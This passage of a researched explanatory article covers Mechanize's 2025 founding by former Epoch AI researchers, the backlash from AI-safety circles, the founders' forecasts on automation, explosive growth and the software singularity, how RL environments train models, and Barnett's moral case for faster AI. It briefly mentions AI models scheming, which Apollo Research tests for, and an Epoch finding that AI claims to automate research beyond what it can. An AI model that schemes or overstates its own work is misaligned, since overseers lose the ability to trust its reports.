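# The founding of Mechanize and the dispute over AI forecasters who start automation companies

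## Epoch AI, Mechanize and the events of 2022 to 2026

Mechanize is a San Francisco company that builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data for artificial intelligence (AI). Its declared aim is to automate all human work. Three researchers from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures and forecasts AI progress, announced the company in April 2025, and a dispute began within days. Part of Epoch's money had come from donors who fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Some people in those donors' circles accused the founders of changing sides. Others said that Epoch's research had been contributing to AI development all along. The founders think that faster automation would make people much richer, and at least one of them denies that they were ever on the side they are accused of leaving. In the summer of 2026, Google hired the company's chief executive and more than a dozen of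 its engineers.

### Epoch AI and trend research

Seven people launched Epoch in mid-2022: Jaime Sevilla (who became its director), Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Eduardo Infante-Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. They wanted to know when and how "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the effective altruism movement, was its fiscal sponsor, providing the new group with a legal and financial home. The first advertised jobs paid between $60,000 and $80,000 a year.

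The group did trend research, which meant measuring the inputs and results of AI development, such as computing power, data, algorithms and test scores, and extrapolating them. This work followed the example of *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a paper the team had published a few months before the launch. The paper estimated the training compute of more than 100 AI systems from across the history of the field, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train each one, and plotted the estimates against time. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate.

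If training compute grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years it is *g* to the power *t* times its starting value, and it doubles every ln 2 / ln *g* years. If *g* is 4, for example, compute doubles every six months and grows about a thousandfold in five years. Because the growth compounds, a small error in *g* becomes a large error after a decade. Nor can the trend alone show whether there will be enough money, chips, electricity and text to sustain it, and much of Epoch's later work dealt with those limits. The group also planned forecasting models drawn from economics and statistics. The measured trends would be inputs to the models, and the models would show which trends were worth measuring next.

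Epoch also builds and runs benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare AI models. Its best-known benchmark is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), an essay by Sevilla, says the group had also piloted benchmarks for software engineering and for remote work, which is close to what Mechanize later chose to work on. The essay mentions these only as pilots, and Epoch's interest in testing AI on office work does not show that the founders took anything the group had built when they left.

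By 2025 Epoch had paying clients as well as donors. According to Sevilla, the clients included Google, the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Electric Power Research Institute, which wanted to know how much electricity AI would use. He says Epoch tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do and uses the profit to fund its free public data.

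Donors who worry about AI could use these forecasts to decide what to fund. If machines that can do most human work are thirty years away, a funder has time to train students and support basic research. If they are five years away, the money is better spent on methods that work on existing models and on laws that can pass quickly. Epoch made much the same case in its founding announcement, which named grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers as the people whose decisions depended on such forecasts. A government that wants to regulate only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power also needs to know how many developers the rule would cover this year, and how many it would cover in three years if the threshold stayed the same. AI companies already know much of this but outsiders mostly do not, and Epoch AI says it does its data work to close that gap.

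None of this requires a view on whether AI should go faster or slower. Sevilla has pointed out that two well-known forecasts of early superintelligence, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, rely heavily on Epoch's work, although he agrees with neither. In the 2025 essay he describes Epoch's staff as split on whether advancing AI will benefit society, and the organisation as "decidedly neutral" on the question. That essay came out seven weeks after the Mechanize announcement, so it is better evidence of how Epoch wanted to be seen after the dispute than of what donors understood in 2022.

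### The three founders

Besiroglu, the most senior of the three, had co-founded Epoch and been its associate director, and he became chief executive of Mechanize. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett had been researchers at Epoch. All three had worked on the economics of automation as well as on trends in AI. Before Mechanize launched, Epoch's newsletter published an essay arguing that most of AI's value would come from automating work broadly, and the company is largely a bet that this argument is right.

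The founders had also been open about their doubts about the usual case for AI risk. Barnett in particular was known for openly contrarian views, and one listener thought he and Erdil came close to mocking the traditional arguments in a long recorded debate with each other. Tao Lin, who had talked with all three over several years, recalled that they discussed safety in good faith but never struck him as opposed to acceleration. "I don't feel betrayed," he wrote. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted that remark, along with many angrier ones, in *You Better Mechanize*, the most detailed contemporary account of the launch, which he published under his usual handle, thezvi. He calls Epoch an AI safety organisation and the new company a pivot away from its work. He finds the founders' decision easy to explain if one accepts their beliefs, though he thinks many of those beliefs are wrong.

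Accounts of who left Epoch, and when, differ slightly. Dyos (2025) reported in Fortune's *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, based on the founders' posts on X, that Barnett had already left by the time of the announcement, while Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay at Epoch "for another month or so". For some weeks, then, two employees of a neutral research group were publicly recruiting for a company with a large stake in the group's subject. Sevilla's essay of June 5 describes the departures as past, so Besiroglu and Erdil left within six weeks of Dyos's report.

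The accounts also differ by one on the number of people involved. Sevilla says that Besiroglu "and three other employees left" to create Mechanize, which makes four people, but the company's announcement has three signatures. Most likely, a fourth Epoch employee joined early without the title of founder, but neither account gives a name, and the discrepancy could also be a mistake.

Before Mechanize was founded, Marius Hobbhahn, another of Epoch's original seven, had left to start Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that their developers did not intend. Sevilla cites the two ventures as proof that people with opposite beliefs about AI can work at Epoch for a while and then go their own ways. He adds that if former staff want to make money from work they did at Epoch, the organisation might negotiate a deal with them "at a fair price". He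 does not say whether it did so with Mechanize.

### The announcement of April 2025

*Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is dated April 17, 2025, and Firstpost's *US researcher launches startup to replace all working humans with AI bots* (2025) confirms that Besiroglu posted the news on X that day. The announcement set out the company's plan to build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and data for training AI models, with the aim of making possible "the full automation of the economy".

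The founders promised to sell training environments to the makers of AI models, not to build a rival model. An environment is a simulated workplace in which a model attempts tasks and learns from an automatic score. The founders wanted theirs to cover everything people do in their jobs, including the parts that are hard to write down: using a computer, finishing long tasks that have no clear standard of success, coordinating with colleagues, and changing priorities when something gets in the way. They acknowledged several obstacles. Models at the time were unreliable, lost track of information over long contexts, struggled to act on their own initiative and to handle images alongside text, and could not carry out long plans "without going off the rails".

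The three founders based their plan on the expectation that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary labour. Many people in the industry instead expected the most value to come from scientific genius on demand, an idea known by the catchphrase "geniuses in a data center". The founders noted that workers are paid about $18 trillion a year in the United States and around $60 trillion worldwide, and called the market potential "absurdly large".

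Those two widely reported numbers add up what workers earn now. They are a fair measure of how much human work there is to replace, but a poor guide to what a seller of automation could earn, because a machine that does a job cheaply also drives down the price of that job. Mechanize's own share would be smaller still, since it supplies the companies that make AI models rather than employers. The founders' larger promise, which doesn't depend on revenue, is that full automation would bring explosive economic growth (economists who use the phrase mean roughly 30% a year or more), "vast abundance" and much higher living standards. They wanted this to happen as soon as possible.

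The version of the announcement now on the company's site lists six backers: Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; the investor Daniel Gross; Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe; Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviewed Besiroglu and Erdil at length around the time of the launch; Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher; and Marcus Abramovitch. The text that thezvi copied in April 2025 also includes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. It is unclear why his name was later dropped, and an investor can have many ordinary reasons for not wanting to be listed. *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese-language article in 凤凰网 based on reporting by Business Insider, includes Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, among the backers.

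Mechanize started with a much narrower target than the whole economy. Besiroglu told TechCrunch in the first week that the immediate focus was white-collar work, which needs no robots. By June the focus had narrowed to one occupation. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025), which summarises a New York Times article, names software engineering as the early target and quotes Besiroglu telling an audience in San Francisco that he wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible". More than a year later, the company promised the automation of all valuable work on its website, but it sold training environments and tests for AI models that write software.

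### First reactions

Most of the charges against the founders and Epoch appeared within a week. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, praised the founders' earlier work but thought that automating most labour would be "a huge loss for most humans" and would help set off runaway machine intelligence. Jan Kulveit, who studies how people might slowly lose influence over an economy and a state that no longer need them, thought it reckless to hurry towards full automation without an answer to that problem. One user on X, whom Dyos quotes, took the launch as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been "directly feeding into frontier capability work". Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety and governance at OpenAI, objected that Mechanize was trying to advance the ability to act autonomously, which looked like the slowest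 part of general intelligence to arrive. Holly Elmore, the executive director of the protest group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Others asked whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch, a nonprofit, to use its benchmarks. Some readers now doubted the integrity of all of Epoch's work.

The company also had supporters, some of them unexpected. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, at first welcomed it as a push towards specialised tools and away from general superintelligence, which he considers the dangerous direction. Ngo disagreed, calling the plan one of the least specialised AI products he had ever heard a company pitch. The text of the announcement supports his reading, because nearly every job involves long tasks, coordination and shifting priorities. Another defence was that critics were overrating a start-up, since new companies often announce enormous goals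 and seldom reach them.

Much of the criticism came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. A large part of the movement has come to regard AI as the gravest danger of the century. Epoch had ties to the movement. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of the movement's work on AI risk, gave Epoch money, and an Open Philanthropy researcher, Tom Davidson, advised the group. In early 2023 Epoch asked for donations on the movement's main online forum to cover its costs through September 2025, and it was still advertising jobs there in December 2024. Three months before the launch, Sevilla had written that he took AI risks seriously and thought them worth preparing for.

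People who had met Epoch in that setting could easily assume it belonged to their community, but opinion was divided even there. Several participants in the forum's discussion of the launch had always thought of Epoch as a group that tried to understand AI without taking a side, and one attributed the disappointment to readers who had assumed, without asking, that Epoch shared their outlook. Journalists were inconsistent too. Dyos describes Epoch as both an "artificial intelligence governance institution" and an industry watchdog in the same article. After talking with Besiroglu, Ngo reported that Besiroglu denied the founders had been part of the AI safety community. Ngo softened his criticism only slightly, because he thought the founders had gained enough from dealing with that community for it to still apply.

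Sevilla made it harder to blame the three founders without also blaming Epoch. Epoch's X account shared the announcement and wished its departing colleagues luck. In the following days, Sevilla said that he had grown more sceptical of AI risk over the years, and that on balance he personally supported faster development, partly because his older relatives might live to benefit from it. He also said that he was staying at Epoch and speaking for himself. thezvi reads him as someone who cares about safety, worries mainly about the concentration of power, and has strong motives for wanting AI sooner.

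### Timeline

- Early 2022: The future Epoch team publishes *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*.
- Mid-2022: Epoch launches with seven founders.
- January 2025: Epoch comes under criticism over OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath.
- April 17, 2025: Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil announce Mechanize.
- Late April to early June 2025: Besiroglu and Erdil leave Epoch, which Barnett had left before the launch.
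- June 5, 2025: Sevilla publishes his account of what Epoch is and is not.
- April 2026: Mechanize raises $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, according to 凤凰网.
- May 2026: The company releases GBA Eval, a test that gives an AI model 24 hours to write, from nothing, a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance games console.
- August 5, 2026: Business Insider reports that Google is negotiating a deal with Mechanize. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up*, relays the price under discussion, more than $1.5 billion, or three times the April valuation.
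- August 2026: Besiroglu joins Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to his LinkedIn profile.
- September 12, 2026: News reaches the Chinese press, again through Business Insider, that Google has completed the deal. 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) gives no final price. Mechanize carries on under a new chief executive and without its founding team, though Besiroglu is the only founder whom the article places at Google.

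## The forecast behind the company

The founders did not expect Mechanize to reach its goal soon. Nine days after the launch, Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) gave a median estimate of about twenty years until the full automation of remote work, by which he meant every job that people can do from home on a computer.

The founders expected a long wait for the same reason they saw a business opportunity in automation. They thought AI models lacked particular abilities that ordinary jobs require, and would lack them until somebody built the material to train them. The plan could make money only if most of AI's value lay in ordinary work, models were failing at that work because they could not stay reliable over long tasks, and training in simulated workplaces could fix this. The founders also held that a software singularity, a runaway speed-up in which AI systems improve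 AI software without needing much more hardware, was unlikely. If they were right, automating programmers was no more dangerous than automating anyone else.

### Ordinary work and research

Erdil and Barnett made the economic case before the launch, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They disagreed with the heads of two big laboratories, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had both described faster science as the main way AI would benefit people.

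Erdil and Barnett started from American growth figures for 1988 to 2022, when output per unit of labour grew by about 1.9% a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of that to research funded by private firms. Erdil and Barnett added a similar amount for public research, bringing the contribution of research to 0.4 points, or a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more capital to work with, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how.

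They then compared elasticities, which measure the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1%. For labour in the United States, the elasticity is about 0.6, roughly five times their figure for research. The country also spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour, and a firm that makes a discovery keeps only part of the benefit. They therefore concluded that AI laboratories would earn more from agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps) doing standard office work than from Nobel-level reasoners assisting biologists.

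Research also involves a lot of ordinary work. Erdil and Barnett judged that only six of the 14 tasks a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists could be done by abstract reasoning alone, including only one of the five most important. The top task on the list is handling toxic materials safely. They argued that an AI able to take over the whole job could already do most other jobs, so a large share of ordinary work would be automated before research was.

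Growth accounts of this kind measure what research contributed while researchers were scarce and expensive, so they are weak evidence about a world with a thousand times as many. The paper also concedes that a well-known alternative estimate, which credits all productivity growth to research, gives it an elasticity of about 0.3. Labour's elasticity is still larger, but only by a factor of two. A cure for cancer would also be worth far more to patients than its sales would add to national income, though this matters less to a start-up choosing its market than to someone deciding what AI is good for.

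In April 2025, Patel, the podcaster who had invested in Mechanize, raised the natural objection with Erdil and Besiroglu that the great difference between 1750 and today seems to be technology. Erdil replied with the example of the light bulb. The idea of heating something until it glows was simple, but Edison had to test many filaments, and then build power stations and lines because homes had no electricity. On this view, most of the work of progress goes into building and supplying things, which takes labour of every kind.

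### Explosive growth

The founders' promise of "vast abundance" goes back to a paper that two of them wrote at Epoch. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviewed a dozen arguments about whether AI could push growth past the 30% threshold, roughly ten times the usual rate in rich countries.

Their argument starts from a limit on today's economy. A country can save part of its income and buy more machines with it, but it cannot buy more people. In a simple model, output is

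*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3

where *L* is labour, *K* is capital and *A* is productivity. If *K* doubles and *L* stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2^0.3, which is only 23%. Each further doubling of machines costs twice as much and brings the same modest gain, so growth from investment alone peters out. Now suppose AI can do any job. Savings can then buy workers as well as machines. Doubling both doubles output, the larger output pays for another doubling, and the returns no longer shrink.

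How fast this goes depends on the cost of an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu worked out that growth passes 30% a year if

*c* ≤ 150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

where *c* is the cost in dollars of the computing power and electricity for an AI that does one person's work, and *s* is the share of output that the economy saves. They estimated *c* by assuming that software could match the brain's efficiency, that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and that chips cost what they did in 2023. That came to $15,000. The condition then requires a savings rate of about 20%, which Western countries have managed in the past. If the brain really performs ten times as many operations, *c* is $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. The authors admit that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at 2023 prices, but they expected the price of computing power to halve about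 every two and a half years.

AI workers could also do research, which would raise *A*. Ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so the paper examines whether the gain from more researchers outweighs that drag. In its model, growth accelerates if two terms add up to more than 1. The first is the returns to scale on everything money can buy, where 1 would mean that doubling those inputs doubles output. The second is a term for the returns to research, which the paper sets at 0.32 based on American data. The first term then only has to exceed 0.68, so growth could accelerate even if scarce land or minerals held the economy back somewhat.

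Economists usually reply that something always remains scarce. As automated goods become cheap, people spend more of their money on whatever machines cannot do, and the sectors that are slow to improve limit overall growth, which is known as the Baumol effect. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this but try to quantify it. Let *f* be the share of tasks that AI cannot do, and let *ρ* be a negative number that is lower when tasks are harder to substitute for one another. If the automated tasks become almost free and all workers move into the remaining ones, output rises by a factor of *f*^((1−*ρ*)/*ρ*). With *f* at 10% and *ρ* at −1, output rises a hundredfold. Spread over ten years, that is growth of nearly 60% a year, but over twenty years it is about 26%, which is below the threshold for explosive growth. With *f* at 25% and *ρ* at −2, output rises only eightfold, and growth is explosive only if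 the change takes less than eight years. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the second pair of values pessimistic. Studies of how far capital replaces labour today give them reasonable support, but those studies describe an economy where people still do most of the work.

They treated physical limits in the same way. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and cities and other built-up land cover only one or two percent of the habitable surface, so output could grow a hundredfold without any gain in efficiency. Capital takes time to build, but China has sustained growth of around 10% a year. Regulation worried them more, and Erdil later told Patel that it was the strongest of the objections. He thought it reasonable to give governments a 10% or 20% chance of coordinating well enough to prevent explosive growth. The review put the odds of widespread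 automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, which is much more hesitant than the launch announcement.

### What the models lacked

All of this depends on AI being able to do a whole job, which it could not do in 2025. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) described a paradox: models beat most human engineers at narrow coding tasks, yet any engineer who used them had to watch them closely. They attributed this to the same shortcomings that the launch announcement had listed.

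Erdil's best example was Anthropic's Claude playing the video game Pokémon Red. Claude had been trained on a lot of text about the game and could probably have told a player how to get out of a cave called Mount Moon, but he said it got stuck there for 48 hours when it played. He and Besiroglu explained such failures by Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines do well at things people find hard, such as chess and long multiplication, and badly at things people find easy. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine movement and perception, but very little time to improve the ability to do algebra. People who excel at programming contests are usually capable engineers in other ways too, but a machine that excels at them may not be.

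Besiroglu also told Patel that over the previous decade or so, AI had gained one major ability, such as playing complex games or using language well, about every three years. Each had come with roughly a thousandfold increase in training compute. He thought the world could afford perhaps another three or four orders of magnitude before data centres, chip factories and power plants took up a sizeable share of its output. At a thousandfold per ability, that is enough for one more, but he could name several that were missing. The count is loose because there is no agreed list of major abilities, but it shows why the founders' timelines were so long.

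They saw the problem as a lack of data, not a failure of deep learning. Nobody could have trained GPT-4 on the text that existed in digital form in 1980, even with enough chips. The internet later supplied the text by accident. No comparable data existed for everyday office work, so somebody would have to create it.

### How an RL environment trains a model

The simulated workplaces that Mechanize set out to build are called reinforcement learning (RL) environments. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) proposed a type it called replication training, in which the model must copy an existing program. It suggested starting with small command-line tools.

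Suppose the tool shortens text by counting repeated letters, so that "aaab" becomes "a3b1". The maker of the environment prepares a written specification, the original program, a sealed virtual computer with an editor and a terminal, and a grader. The model receives a prompt with the specification and an instruction to write a program that behaves exactly like the original, which it does not see.

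The training system opens eight copies of the virtual computer and lets the model try once in each. The attempts differ because the model picks its words and commands partly at random. In one, it writes the program, tests it on a row of twelve identical letters, notices that the output is wrong and fixes the bug. In another, it tests the program on "aaab", gets the right answer and stops. When an attempt ends, the grader feeds 200 fresh inputs to the model's program and to the original, and compares the outputs. The reward is 1 if all 200 match and 0 otherwise.

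Say that two attempts earn a 1 and six earn a 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful attempts are 0.75 above average and the failures 0.25 below. The training system now adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. In the simplest version, the adjustment is proportional to the sum, over all eight attempts, of

(*r* − average *r*) × ∇ log *p*

where *r* is an attempt's reward, *p* is the probability the model gave to the steps it took, and ∇ log *p* is the direction in which to move the parameters so as to make those steps more likely. Steps from the two good attempts become a little more probable and steps from the six bad ones a little less. No one tells the model that testing unusual inputs is good practice. If attempts that include such tests succeed more often, then over thousands of tasks the habit grows stronger.

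If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the sum is zero and the model learns nothing. Erdil and colleagues therefore wanted to train the model first on records of professionals at work, so that it would succeed at least some of the time, and then use RL.

The founders thought the field needed far more of this. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person would need about six years of continuous work to solve them. Barnett and colleagues estimated that using as much computing power for RL as laboratories used for a large model's initial training would require tasks equivalent to about 10,000 years of human work. Windows Server 2008 and the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* each took about that much work to make. They expected that models trained on sufficiently varied tasks would stop memorising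 narrow tricks and learn general habits of work, much as GPT-3 had gained general abilities by training on a large part of the internet. They based this prediction on analogy and acknowledged that they had little data on how much RL the change would require.

The grader is the weak point. It can check whether two programs give the same output, but it cannot easily tell whether the code will be very hard to maintain, or whether a customer with a vague request got what they wanted. Erdil and colleagues make this point and add that without such grading, nobody can know whether an AI is an independent engineer or just a tool that saves engineers time. The difficulty of grading may help explain why a company founded on the value of broad automation began with programmers, since a machine can run and compare programs but cannot do the same with a sales call or a difficult meeting. Barnett and colleagues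 doubted that replication training would be the last step to full automation, because a sophisticated coder need not be any good at management. They also expected software engineering to be among the first office jobs that AI enters and among the last that it takes over completely.

### The software singularity

Programming is also a large part of AI research, so the choice alarmed people who worry about runaway AI. In a software singularity, AI systems that do research find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more and smarter AI researchers, and the cycle repeats.

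Erdil and Besiroglu take the argument seriously. Epoch's estimates of how quickly software ideas get harder to find suggested that such a singularity would be about as likely as not if research effort were all that mattered. But they object that progress also depends on chips, because researchers test ideas by training models. Software efficiency in AI and the computing power available for experiments had both been growing three- to fourfold a year, which the founders took as a sign that the efficiency gains depended on computing power. Besiroglu also pointed out that advances tend to come from laboratories with plenty of chips, and that several famous advances, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models), were ways of getting more out of the hardware.

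How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, a shortage of one input limits output, however much there is of the other. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. With that value, and equal weight on thinking and experiments in the standard formula, an unlimited supply of AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would raise research output only about fivefold. But no one has a good estimate for AI research itself, and with an elasticity of 1 or more there would be no such limit.

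Patel objected that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with far less hardware, and that a survey of AI researchers had found they would expect to keep about a third of their progress with a thirtieth of their computing power. Erdil answered that one researcher who loses access to chips still benefits from what everyone else discovers with theirs. An informative test would be to cut the whole industry's supply, which has never happened. Besiroglu thought laboratories had some relevant evidence from giving different teams different amounts of computing power, but he did not believe any of it had been published.

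The founders rely on bottlenecks to rule out a software singularity, but play them down when economists raise them against the founders' forecast of explosive growth. They answer that a software singularity has to run on existing chips, while an automated economy can build more chips, factories and power stations as it grows. This is consistent, but it makes the growth forecast depend on whatever an automated economy cannot quickly build or obtain, including permission to build.

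Erdil called his own arguments against the singularity "not very strong" and gave a dramatic version of it about a 10% chance of happening within a decade. In that version, AI algorithms would improve ten times faster than before for at least a few months in a row, while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. A 10% chance is low enough to leave out of a business plan, but it is a poor basis for claiming that automating software engineering carries no special danger, because a one-in-ten chance of such rapid progress would matter a great deal in almost any assessment of risk.

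### The forecasts since April 2025

Erdil told Patel that he expected AI to be able to do literally everything people can do remotely "around 2045". Besiroglu expected this about five years, or 20%, sooner. People often quote the founders as expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the board, in thirty years, but that number comes from Patel's question and the title of the chapter in which he asked it. Epoch's podcast had used the same number a few weeks earlier in the title of Erdil and Barnett's debate, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*. Erdil's essay also gave a chance of around 30% to full automation of remote work within ten years. Eighteen months of evidence cannot refute a forecast that wide, but it can make the forecast look more or less likely.

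The evidence on long tasks has moved towards the optimists' view. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When Patel raised the subject in April 2025, the horizon was doubling about every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out shortly before Mechanize was announced, had a horizon of one hour, while Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of more than five hours. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, beyond which METR considers measurements with its current tasks unreliable.

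Erdil objected to these tests before any of those results existed. METR's tasks have to be compact and self-contained, with a clear measure of success, and he said that real research problems are nothing like that. The objection still holds, and an employer would not keep a worker who failed half the time. Part of the founders' description of what models lack is now out of date, because the best models no longer typically lose track of well-defined tasks after an hour. But METR's chart provides little evidence about whether they can cope with vague instructions and changing priorities.

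The longer horizons also match what the founders hoped RL would bring. But they are only indirect evidence for that idea, because models also grew larger and software improved over the same period. A proper test would train two otherwise identical models, one with rich and varied environments and one without, and then compare their work in an unfamiliar office.

Erdil had suggested tracking revenue instead, particularly that of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. He estimated that full automation of remote work would correspond to Nvidia revenue of about $20 trillion a year. If the company kept growing exponentially at its earlier pace, it would get there in seven or eight years. He expected growth to slow markedly, partly because annualised revenue had been rising by a steady $20 billion or so each quarter, which was a shrinking percentage of the total. That slowdown has not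 happened. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $96.2 billion, up 106% in a year. That is about $385 billion a year, compared with roughly $270 billion if the $20 billion increases had continued. If revenue kept doubling every year, it would pass $20 trillion in under six years. But chip sales reflect what AI companies expect to need as well as the work AI is doing now, and the dot-com boom, which Erdil used as an example of a sudden slowdown, went through ten doublings before it stalled.

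His argument about computing power also looks less secure. He thought AI would become more important than human labour at about the time its chips matched the computing power of all human brains combined, which he did not expect for some twenty years. He estimated that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 had about the power of four million brains. In October 2026 Epoch AI published an analysis suggesting that the chips now being installed could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. An agent may need less computing power than a brain, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the supply of computing power is growing quickly.

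The laboratories' reports on their own research are relevant to the software singularity. Erdil and colleagues predicted in May 2025 that AI would soon write the vast majority of code, and a year later Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code it merged. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's share, and people supervise the work. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

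Outside evaluations have been less favorable. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. In October, Epoch AI examined whether AI can automate AI research and concluded, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

These reports fit the founders' view that writing code is only part of a researcher's job. They fit less well with Erdil and Barnett's prediction that AI would automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could take over research. If Anthropic's figure is even roughly right, a substantial amount of research at one laboratory shifted to AI in six months, though leading a quarter of the work under supervision is still far from taking it over.

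*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by nine economists and AI researchers, examines whether such help can become self-sustaining. It defines self-sustaining acceleration as a speed-up in AI progress that continues without more people, chips or other outside inputs. In the model, this depends on the product of three quantities: how much extra research effort improves algorithms, how much more capable AI adds to research effort, and how much better algorithms add to AI's capabilities. If the product is above 1, each round of improvement produces a larger one. If it is below 1, AI speeds up research for as long as other inputs keep growing, but the acceleration cannot continue without them.

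They measured capability with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For the loop to sustain itself, a one-point rise on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the actual gain at around 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. This is well below the threshold, which supports the founders' judgement about the present. But they found that the figure has been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

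The paper neither strengthens nor weakens the founders' main argument from 2025. It identifies only one study of how far research effort can replace experiments, and that study was inconclusive. It also has no data on how much of their research budgets laboratories spend on running AI models. Its threshold and its estimate both depend on rough numbers, and a moderate error in either could close the gap between them. A software singularity looks somewhat more plausible than when Erdil gave it a 10% chance, mainly because AI now does much more of the work that would start one.

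Cunningham and colleagues describe another possibility, which neither side had emphasized. AI could become very good at improving algorithms, where results are quick to check, but improve much more slowly at the rest of the economy's work. The founders would then have been too confident about the singularity, but right that ordinary work is harder to automate than it looks. Their claim that most of AI's value lies in ordinary work would remain unsettled, because that value would be realized only when somebody automated the work.

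The explosive growth model is the hardest part of the case to test, since it describes an economy in which AI can already do nearly any job. The cost of AI can be observed now, and it is falling faster than the 2023 review assumed. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that hardware prices would halve every two and a half years, or fall by about a quarter each year. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling thirteenfold a year. That figure covers more than hardware. Such a decline would lower the cost per AI worker, *c*, much sooner than the review expected, but only for models that can do the job.

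## The moral argument for faster automation

If full automation would make people as rich as the founders expect, every year of waiting for it has a cost. Barnett builds his moral case for speed on that cost. He put the case most briefly in an online thread, *casebash's Shortform*, after Chris Leong, who posts as casebash, had called Mechanize irresponsible for starting with software engineering. Set out in steps, Barnett's argument is:

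1. Faster AI development will bring large medical, technological and economic benefits sooner, to people who are alive today.
2. Going faster will not predictably cause long-term harms large enough to outweigh those benefits.
3. Speeding up AI is therefore likely to be good for the world.

Barnett said he would not expect the company's work to do harm overall even if he thought a software singularity was coming.

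In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) observes that people seldom ask what a policy will do over billions of years unless it concerns AI. Experts cannot agree on what housing rules will do over twenty or thirty years, and he doubts that anyone can predict AI's effects any better over a vastly longer period. He therefore judges faster AI by its short-term effects, which he thinks are the only ones anyone can foresee with much confidence.

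Barnett does not hold a purely "person-affecting" view, the philosophical term for one that counts only the interests of existing people. In earlier comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he described his ethics as a mixture of personal attachments and concern for everyone who matters morally. He thought the case for speed was strong for living people, but he withheld judgement on the very long run because he found the arguments for delay weak and uncertain. He also said that adequate safety measures must accompany the speed.

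The idea is older than Mechanize. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, makes the point that a person-affecting view favours developing advanced technology quickly, because it might save people who would otherwise die in the coming century.

### What a year of delay costs

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths. If delaying AI by a year also delayed the cures by a year, 30 million people would die whom AI could have saved.

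Now suppose the extra year also makes AI safer. With 8.2 billion people alive, lowering the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average. The delay therefore breaks even if it lowers that chance by

30 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.37 percentage points.

The result moves in proportion to the share of deaths that AI could prevent:

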